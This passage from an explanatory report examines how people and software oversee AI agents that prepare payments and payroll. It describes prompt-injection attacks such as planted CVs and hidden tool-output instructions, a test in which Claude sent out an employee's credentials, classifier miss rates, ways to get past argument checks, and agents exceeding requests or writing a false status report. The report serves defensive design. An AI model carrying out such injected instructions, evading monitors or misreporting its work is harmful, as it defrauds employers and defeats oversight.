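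It also isn't clear how many companies the figures cover. Bacudo (2026), in *Coupa launches largest AI release for procurement teams*, attributes all 14 batches to a single customer, but Coupa's own wording could describe one customer or several. The "over 450 customers" in Coupa's announcement are users of any of its more than 50 agents.

### What an approver can learn from a total

The average batch contained 171 payments totaling $1.44 million, or about $8,400 per payment. If an attacker added one false payment of that size, the total would rise by about 0.6%.

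Genuine batches probably vary by far more. If payment sizes vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to their $8,400 average, the standard deviation of a 171-payment total is √171 × $8,400, or about $110,000, which is 7.6% of the batch. An approver who questioned only totals more than two standard deviations above the average could miss $220,000 of false payments, or 26 payments of average size, in an otherwise average batch. Coupa hasn't published how much payment sizes vary, but most companies have a few very large supplier bills, which would make the totals vary even more.

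A total is much more useful when the approver knows exactly what it should be. Infor's *Options for invoice release and approval*, a guide to the company's accounting software, describes checking a batch against a control total for its invoices. If someone other than the agent calculates the control total, an extra $8,400 payment produces a mismatch of $8,400, however large the batch. The check misses a changed account number, because the amount stays the same. It also misses a fake invoice that entered the system before anyone calculated the control total.

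The approver could instead read every line. At ten seconds each, 171 lines take about half an hour, and all 14 batches would take under seven hours, or 80 minutes a week. Coupa says one company saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week for about $27 in AI credits, and savings like that could cover the cost of the approver's time. But ten seconds is only enough to notice an unfamiliar name, not to check an account number against a file, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the end of a 171-line batch.

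Some payment products encourage even less reading. Weel's *How do I approve a batch payment* tells approvers that they are approving the release of funds, not the invoices, which colleagues have already approved one by one. It does tell them to check that the account balance covers the total. This division of work is sensible if the earlier approvers checked the bank details, but if they checked only what the company had bought, nobody has checked where the money is going.

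In *Approve Batch*, a demonstration page for its business customers, U.S. Bank calls approvals the best way to protect a company from fraud. The hint below reads "Click Select All, then click Approve."

The approver also needs a way to hold back a payment she doubts. With Infor's batch release, she must release all the invoices in the batch or none, so questioning one supplier delays payment to the other 170. Oracle's *Approving, Rejecting, or Editing Payment Batches* describes a better arrangement, in which a user can deselect individual bills and submit the rest. An approver is more likely to question a payment if doing so delays only that payment.

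### A staged payment, step by step

An approver can stop a payment only if the software has prepared it without sending it. Oracle's *Approving Payment Batches* states the basic rule, which is that a batch doesn't go for processing until someone approves it. To enforce that rule against an agent, a company needs to divide the work between the agent, a person and a separate program:

1. The agent writes a proposal, which is a record of the payee, account number, amount and payment date. Its access token lets it create proposals and nothing more.
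2. The payment system marks the record as pending. The agent can't change that status.
3. An authorised person logs in to the payment system and accepts or refuses the proposal.
4. A separate process, with credentials that the agent never holds, sends exactly the payment in the approved record and marks the record as used.
5. If nobody answers by the deadline, the request expires and the agent has to submit a new one.

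An existing API may already impose part of this division. Coupa's documentation for its payments API lists only two operations, reading payments and marking them as exported to the accounts. An agent that can use only that API can't create or release a payment.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes sample code for the whole sequence, using an expense claim as the example. The claim has an amount, a description and the requester's name. The program checks that the amount is greater than zero and saves a copy of the claim. It then reports the claim as pending, with a message such as "Awaiting approval for $120", and waits up to seven days for approval. Cloudflare stores the state of the waiting program, so the agent doesn't have to keep running. When approval arrives, the program processes the saved copy.

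Using the saved copy is the best feature of the design. If the agent changes the amount in its own notes during those seven days, the change does not affect the claim the program processes.

Cloudflare offers the code as a pattern for developers to adapt, and they would have to add several checks before using it for payments. The function that records an approval takes the approver's name as an ordinary input, and the sample doesn't compare that name with a login or with the claimant's name. An agent able to call the function could therefore approve its own claim as "finance manager". Gusto's `confirmed` parameter doesn't prove consent for the same reason. The payment system should take the approver's name from their login.

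The main sample also doesn't check whether an approval has arrived. It logs the approver's name, if there is one, and then processes the claim. Cloudflare's separate example about timeouts does include a check, which raises an error if there is no approval. If an expired wait returns nothing, as that example assumes, the main sample would process a claim that everyone had ignored for a week. The processing step only creates an identifier, so no money would move, but if a developer put a bank transfer there, the code would pay claims that nobody had approved.

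A smaller problem is that the program creates that identifier in the last step, after approval. If a transfer succeeded but the confirmation got lost, a second attempt would carry a new identifier, and the bank could not easily recognise it as a duplicate. Creating the identifier with the proposal would avoid this.

Seven days is also too long for payroll, where the request must expire before the submission deadline. Cloudflare has code that sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. But an expired payroll request leaves everyone unpaid, which puts pressure on the last available approver to accept whatever is on the screen. Holding doubtful payments separately would let the approver release ordinary wages on time and leave a payment to a new account, for example, until the next day.

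### Paychex's four tiers and AWS's three

Paychex's *Agentic AI in Payroll Operations*, a June 2026 article from the US payroll company, sorts payroll tasks by what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could correct it before it reached an employee or a regulator. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* does the same for agents in general, using impact and reversibility. The two schemes line up fairly well:

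| Paychex tier | What the agent does | Examples | Nearest AWS tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acts alone | Flagging missing time entries | Autonomous |
| 2 | Acts, and a person reviews the work | Checking hours against payroll records | Notify |
| 3 | Recommends, and a person approves | Off-cycle payments, bonuses | Approve |
| 4 | Gathers information, and a person decides | Settlements, executive pay changes | None |

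They differ most in the middle of the table. Under AWS's "notify", the action goes ahead and an operator knows about it. Paychex wants a review before the pay cycle closes, which is safer for wages because a person can still correct the run. But in Paychex's table a person reviews everything in tier 2, while in its example a specialist gets only the exceptions. A planted worker with complete paperwork would not be an exception unless someone had written a rule for new workers.

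In its fourth tier, Paychex recognises that a recommendation can influence the person who has to approve it. An executive who receives a settlement figure may only ask whether it looks reasonable, but has to work one out if given the records instead. Paychex is inconsistent about which tasks belong in this tier, since it puts updating wage garnishments (deductions ordered by a court or agency) in tier 3 but handling them in tier 4.

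Neither scheme mentions adding a worker or attaching a bank account, the steps that matter most in the planted-worker fraud. Both steps probably belong in Paychex's tier 3, which includes manual adjustments to employee records. Under AWS's criteria, a new bank account looks reversible because anyone can change it back, but it stops being reversible when the first payment goes out. A company should therefore classify the change by the payment that will follow it.

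AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. It also lists what a reviewer should receive: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent did. The reasoning should be read with some caution, because a manipulated agent may repeat as fact a false claim that the personnel department announced the new worker. The history is more useful because it can show that the claim came from the applicant's CV, provided that the software records the history and the agent can't edit it.

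### Four signs that a payment needs a closer look

A company can write fixed rules that pick out the few payments most likely to be fraudulent. Ordinary software can apply them by comparing each proposed payment with the last approved ones:

| Sign | How software finds it | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| New payee | No approved run has paid this account | Who hired this person or ordered from this supplier? |
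| Changed bank details | The account differs from the one last paid | Did the payee ask for the change? |
| Unusual amount | The payment is outside the payee's normal range | Which record supports the amount? |
| Off-cycle payment | The date is not a scheduled payday | Why can't this wait? |

An off-cycle payment is one made outside the regular payroll schedule, such as a correction for missed hours. These payments deserve attention because the reviewer has no similar run to compare them with, and because people may skip the usual checks when told a payment is urgent.

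Paychex suggests flagging any payment more than 10% outside an employee's normal range. This rule would catch a bonus with an extra zero, but not a diverted wage or a worker planted on the payroll, who has no normal range for comparison.

It also leaves room for small thefts. An employee who normally receives $3,000 every two weeks could get nearly $300 extra in each run without being flagged, or up to $7,800 a year. If the software recalculates the range from the latest payment, the employee could take far more by raising their pay a little less than 10% each time. Eight such increases would roughly double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The comparison should therefore use the salary that someone approved, not the latest payment.

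BILL, which sells payment software to businesses, has a similar feature that flags invoices awaiting approval if they differ from the supplier's billing history. BILL says it flagged about $1.5 billion in mistaken or unusual payments in its 2026 financial year. It doesn't say how many of the unusual payments were correct, so the figure doesn't show how much money the flags saved. If many flags were false alarms, approvers would also learn to ignore them.

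Paychex would let a task move from tier 3 to tier 2 after several consistent pay cycles. Tipalti, another payments company, also expects customers to let its agent do more on its own as their confidence grows. This makes sense for calculation errors, because every pay run tests the agent's arithmetic. It makes much less sense for fraud, because six clean pay cycles in which nobody attacked the agent are no evidence of how it would respond to a planted CV. A company should keep requiring approval for new payees and changed accounts however well the agent has performed, or at least until it has tested the agent with its own planted documents.

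### When to add a second approver or make a call

Payment software commonly requires more approvers for larger payments. Sage Intacct's *Set up AP purchase invoice payment approvals* gives an example with approval levels starting at $100, $2,000 and $10,000, where payments below $100 pass automatically. In an example from Oracle, a payment of 1,300 goes first to an approver with a limit of 1,000 and then to one with a limit of 2,500.

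These limits control how much a company can lose through one careless or dishonest approver. They are less useful for finding a fake payee. With Sage Intacct's levels, a thief could avoid the top approver by sending two invoices for $6,000 instead of one for $12,000. If a company applied its limits to whole batches, a $1.44 million batch would always go to someone very senior, who may know less about the individual suppliers than the clerk who deals with them.

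A second approver is worth the delay when one person's mistake or dishonesty could cause a serious loss. Good candidates are large payments, off-cycle runs and new payees whom the first approver introduced. Like a second agent, the second approver should work from different evidence from the first, such as the signed offer or the department's budget.

Agents complicate the usual rule that people can't approve their own payments. Real Estate Manager's *Troubleshooting and FAQ*, a help page for property software, states that another user must approve the batch and that a high-value batch also needs a senior approver. Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent to prepare an off-cycle payment. If the agent uses her login, the software treats the payment as hers and stops her from approving it. If the agent has its own account, the software treats them as two different users and lets her approve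 a payment she requested. The system needs to record who gave the agent the task and apply the rule to that person as well. Paychex says that whoever configures the agent shouldn't approve its output either.

Changed bank details need a different check, because extra approvers inside the company can't know whether the payee really has a new account. As with diverted wages, someone should phone the payee on a number already on file. For a new employee, the caller should instead contact the manager who supposedly made the hire, because an attacker who invented the employee would also have written the CV and chosen the phone number on it.

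Coupa has two controls that make a false account harder to add. IQVIA's *Manage Multi-Factor Authentication*, a guide for the research company's suppliers on Coupa's portal, says that a supplier needs a second login factor, a code from a text message or an authenticator app, to change its legal entity or payment details. But the payroll pirates at US universities captured codes with a fake sign-in page. Lombardo (2026), in *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here*, describes a new Coupa agent that examines suppliers' bank documents for signs of manipulation before an account goes live. The agent could catch a forged bank statement, but it would miss a fraudster who submits a genuine statement for his own account. A phone call to the supplier would expose that fraud.

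### What an approval must cover

An approver can read every line, phone the right people and still lose the money if someone changes the payment afterwards. Her approval should therefore apply to one exact payment, not to the batch number or "this month's suppliers".

European payment law contains a well-developed version of this rule. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, in which a bank asks a customer for at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Article 5 applies when the customer makes a payment online. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and must generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, since otherwise a payer might see one payee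 and authorise another.

Article 5's separate rule for batches requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees, but not to how much each payee receives. Suppose a batch contains $8,000 for a builder and $400 for a florist, and someone swaps the amounts after approval. The total is still $8,400 and the payees are the same, so on a literal reading the code remains valid while the florist receives $7,600 too much. The bank's other security duties may prevent the swap, but a company designing its own approvals should bind each approval to every line of the batch.

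Article 5 may not apply to many company payments. Article 17 lets a bank skip strong customer authentication for companies that use dedicated payment processes closed to consumers, if the national authority is satisfied that those processes are at least as secure. A large employer that sends its payroll file directly from its own system to the bank may use such a process. Under Article 13, a bank can also skip authentication for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list, but it must authenticate the customer when they add to or change the list. If a fraudulent payee got onto the list, later payments to that payee could go through without authentication.

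The EU is replacing the directive behind these standards. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for that regulation keeps the link to a specific amount and payee and calls for new technical standards, so the batch rule could change.

### If the payee changes after approval

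A company can apply the idea behind Article 5 to its own payments whether or not the law requires it. Suppose a finance manager approves a batch on Monday that includes an $8,400 payment to a printing firm's account ending in 4417. On Tuesday an attacker uses the firm's stolen login to change the account to one ending in 9032. The payment process runs on Wednesday.

If the approved record contains only the printer's supplier number, the process looks up the account on Wednesday, finds 9032 and pays the thief. The audit log correctly shows that the finance manager approved a payment of $8,400 to the printer. Cloudflare's saved copy would not help, because the sample claim contains no account number to save.

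The payment system should instead save the account number with each line on Monday and compute a hash of the payee, account number, amount, currency and payment date. On Wednesday the hash no longer matches, so the system cancels the approval for that payment, returns the payment to pending and shows the manager both account numbers. She calls the printer before deciding.

One hash for the whole batch would also detect the change, but it would cancel all 171 approvals because of one supplier. Anyone who can edit a supplier record could then delay every payment by making a small change shortly before the deadline. With a separate hash for each line, the other 170 payments go out on time. The system also needs a hash of the complete list so nobody can add a 172nd payment after approval.

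For payroll, the simplest policy may be to freeze bank details once someone has approved the run and apply later changes from the next payday. An employee who has just closed her old account would then have to wait for her wages or ask for an off-cycle payment, which would need its own approval. The freeze also doesn't protect against an attacker who changed an account before the approval. The hash would still match, and the manager could catch the fraud only by checking the list of changed accounts.

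## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the attention of approvers

Tying an approval to one exact payment helps only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic has measured how people respond to approval requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code could originally read files without permission, but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network.

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Neither post gives the number of users or prompts covered. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and both posts promote a feature that replaces most of the prompts, so the company had a reason to make the prompts look ineffective.

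### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests and someone who never looked would approve 100%. Claude Code's users refused about 30 requests in 1,000, which means they read at least some of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

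Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. That may well be true, but a programmer can also reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, whereas she would find little to disagree with in a command that lists files.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run automatically. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

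Experienced users turn off approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users run about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, and that this rises to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, says the sample was all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. However, people who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

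Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped approving each step and now intervene when something goes wrong. This can work for code, where a programmer may notice a mistake halfway through and undo it, but it works badly for payroll because a single call to `run_payroll` can pay every employee.

Someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request doesn't necessarily trust the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A payroll product that turned ten quick approvals into a standing approval might therefore authorize future requests that a fatigued approver never meant to allow.

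### Planted errors and how many people caught them

A company can measure reviewers' attention by planting a request it knows is bad and counting how many reviewers refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The dangerous command never ran, even when testers approved it, because the vendor had changed only what they saw.

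The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and this may have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in these prompts, but a poor estimate of how often a payroll manager would miss them.

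Two academic studies found higher detection rates with different kinds of error:

| Study | People | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Code defects that passed the supplied checks | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | Seven actions each that went beyond the task | About 60% |

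In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each programmer six Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet most participants still handed in the faulty code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

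A payroll approver faces a similar problem when a run passes every automatic check but includes someone who doesn't work for the company. Her confidence would be very weak evidence that the run was correct. In the coding study, participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect.

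Programming expertise seemed to help. Programmers who described themselves as advanced resolved 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Each of these groups had only six or seven people, but the result suggests choosing approvers who know the payroll well rather than approvers who know AI.

Feedback may also help, at least briefly. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They resolved 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this small result holds more widely, approvers could become less careful again after a single payday without errors.

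*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 11 approved the lounge pass and 30 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some may have welcomed the call, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight.

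None of these studies involved a pay run, so a company that wants to know whether its own approver would catch a fake employee has to test her. A colleague could have the payroll software add one to a staged run and remove it automatically before submission. Even if she caught all 12 in a year of monthly tests, her true detection rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Within a month or two, though, the tests would expose an approver who never looks, and they would remind a careful one what to look for.

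### Fewer prompts with better information

The argument for fewer permission prompts is that approvers run out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a modelled reviewer to argue that sending more actions to a person for approval can make a system less safe.

But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts would not have been enough. Yan's results also suggest this. A second group received ten prompts instead of 18, because a model had already allowed the actions it classified as routine. This group blocked 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly less than the group that reviewed every action. But both groups received so few prompts that fatigue had little time to develop.

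Prompts also have to show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. A prompt for `run_payroll` that shows only the payroll's identifier also leaves out the command's effects.

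A better display may not produce better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company should therefore test an approval screen with planted errors before relying on it.

This approach suits payroll better than coding because the important decisions, such as new names and changed accounts, are rarer. The approver also doesn't need to understand code. Anthropic expects programmers to be able to judge a shell command, but its *How we contain Claude across products* says non-technical staff shouldn't have to. A payroll manager who knows the company's employees can judge a list of names.

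The approver must also be free to say no. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks to limit fatigue, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. In payroll, this means the person who will be blamed for late wages shouldn't be the only one who can stop a doubtful payment.

Yan's third group shows why some actions shouldn't reach a reviewer. These 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They later blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, although they felt as much in control as the other groups did. Participants approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. The study can't show why they approved so many. But "never" blocked every action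 it covered, so a company whose payroll agent doesn't need to change bank details should withhold that permission rather than set it to "ask".

### A second model that judges routine actions

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model handles most approvals. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that from version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan.

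According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode allows actions that only read data, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review and undo later. A model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block any other action. Its fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

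The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. A manipulated agent's explanations therefore can't affect the classifier's decision, and text planted in a document doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate program screens incoming material and adds a warning if the material looks like prompt injection.

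A false alarm is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows. Anthropic's results depend heavily on the test:

| Measure | What Anthropic tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10,000 actual tool calls by its employees | 0.4% |
| Misses | 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised | 17% |
| Misses | 1,000 generated attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
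| Misses | The 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure because it comes from real work, but it is also the least precise. Nine misses in 52 actions are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the classifier may miss more of the actions that nobody noticed.

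In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, an agent told to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) might overwrite the project's history, which the user hasn't agreed to. In payroll, a classifier could just as easily mistake "get Friday's wages ready" for permission to submit the run.

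The best argument for auto mode is that a model doesn't get tired. In the tester study, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and they refused only six that it allowed. Adding their refusals would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. So a tired reviewer adds very little to a good classifier, at least when both look at the same command.

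Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

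Outside companies have also tested auto mode, but Anthropic commissioned or arranged the tests that it reports. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, since only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Yan cites a separate stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

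For payroll, a classifier like this one could catch an action that nobody requested, such as adding an employee when the owner asked for a list of departments. But if she asks the agent to enter this week's new hires, the classifier can't distinguish a planted name from a real one, because it doesn't have the CVs or the signed offers. It would also be unlikely to block `run_payroll` after she asks the agent to run payroll, even if the run includes a planted worker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

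Gusto's engineers use auto mode. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted it because permission prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. But Gusto tells customers who use its payroll connector never to turn on automatic execution. This difference is reasonable, since engineers can usually undo a bad edit before it reaches customers.

Those customers may soon have to check their settings again. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't cover how auto mode will treat a connector's payroll tools. If auto mode can approve their use, ordinary requests could go through without the prompt, which seems to be the connector's only approval step.

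### An enclosure that a payment has to leave

A sandbox makes most approvals unnecessary by limiting what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It doesn't give the number of employees or sessions this covers, and Anthropic's staff may do different work from its customers.

Claude Code's sandbox uses the computer's operating system to restrict the agent. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and its internet traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows only approved sites. Both limits are necessary because a manipulated agent could send out any secret it can read if it had open internet access, and could alter the system to escape the sandbox if it had access to every file.

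A sandbox's limits don't depend on anyone's judgement, unlike the decisions of a reviewer or a classifier. Anthropic describes an internal test in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. A classifier that looks for the user's consent had no basis for blocking this, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outside address, would have stopped the attack.

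A payroll agent can draft a run inside a sandbox, but it must reach the payroll company's API to pay anyone. Fraudulent payment instructions go to the same address as legitimate ones, so restricting which addresses the agent can reach won't block them. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, so a planted file could include an attacker's API key and have Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account. A proxy now rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own token.

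Payroll companies could copy another part of the design. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy holds the credentials for the code repository. It adds them to the agent's requests after checking, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to its assigned branch. A payroll proxy could accept draft payroll runs for one company but refuse to submit them. This is least privilege rather than an enclosure, and someone still has to approve the finished draft.

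### Automation bias and Article 14

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, names it in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

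Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum detection rate. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since Dissanayake's participants left 61% of the hidden defects in place even though they knew the automatic checks were incomplete. Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer could reasonably take this to include giving them time to read a pay run.

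Payroll software isn't automatically high-risk. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, doesn't name payroll. It covers AI for recruiting people (for example, by filtering job applications), evaluating workers' performance, and making decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of employment. An agent that multiplies approved hours by agreed rates probably falls outside the list, but one that sets bonuses from performance ratings it produces probably falls within it. An agent that screens CVs and enters new hires could be high-risk because of the screening. Article 6 exempts some narrow procedural tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

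Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but a ghost employee mainly costs the employer money. Even where the article applies, a system could comply with it and still offer little protection against this fraud.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, including employment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

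## Experiments with fixed rules, fewer tools and human approval

People who approve an agent's requests will miss some of the bad ones, so it matters how many bad requests reach them. Several papers from 2026 measured how much software can reduce that number by limiting an agent's tools and checking its calls. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They tested prompt warnings, fixed rules and a simulated approver on the same tasks, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. None of the tasks involved payroll.

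### From prompt warnings to taint tracking

The agent had 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools only read material, such as emails and web pages, and the attacker hid instructions in what they returned. The other seven could do damage, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or changing a setting on industrial equipment. An attack counted as successful if the agent took a damaging action that the user's request hadn't authorised.

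Some defences try to make the model ignore planted instructions. A prompt warning tells it not to follow instructions in the material it reads, and spotlighting marks that material as untrusted. A detector is an extra model call that checks for planted instructions.

Other defences use a monitor, a program outside the model that checks each call before it runs:

- A tool allow-list permits only the tools that the task needs.
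- Argument checks also examine the values in the call, such as the recipient of an email.
- Task-bound capabilities permit only the actions that the user's request authorises. An agent asked to email a report to Alice can email Alice and nobody else. A further rule restricts what it can send out after reading confidential data.

Argument checks vary widely in quality because an attacker can write the same value in many ways. For example, he might add a second recipient to a list or use an address that ends like an approved one. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 working variants against each monitor. The allow-list let through 27, a naive set of argument checks let through 18, a hardened set let through 6, and the capabilities let through 1. Similarly, if a payroll check reads only the first payee in a list, an attacker can put his own account second.

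The last two defences require a person to approve some tool calls. Each tool has a severity score out of 10, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing equipment settings, and sending out confidential data scores 10. With human approval, software holds any call that scores 8 or more. Taint tracking marks the session as untrusted once the agent has read outside material, and from then on any call that scores 3 or more needs approval too.

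### Results with two small models

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the software defences with two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They ran each defence on each model 156 times with an attack and 78 times without. They did not test human approval or taint tracking with these models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B | Harmless tasks completed, 7B |
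|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Prompt warning | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Naive argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Capabilities | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Capabilities, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

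The prompt warning made no real difference to the smaller model but stopped about a third of the attacks on the larger one. A company that changes its agent's model therefore can't assume that its old warnings still work.

The detector stopped every attack on the larger model, more than the capabilities stopped. But the attacks were fixed texts that nobody rewrote to get past the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to their target bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them over 90% of the time.

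The allow-list gave surprisingly little protection. Two-thirds of the attacks on the larger model still succeeded, because many of them misused a tool that the task needed. A payroll agent that enters hours has the same weakness, because it can't do its job without the tool that enters them.

Hardened argument checks did no better than naive ones here, again because the attacks were fixed. When a simulated attacker varied the values and had 25 attempts, it succeeded against the naive checks 85% of the time and against the hardened ones 31% of the time. A company that tests its checks with a few standard attacks could easily miss this difference.

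The monitors barely reduced task completion. The smaller model completed more tasks with a monitor, because without one it took unauthorised actions on its own in 40% of harmless runs.

Capabilities let through two of the 156 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. All 14 were in the same task, where the agent had permission to write a status report on pressure readings and wrote a false one.

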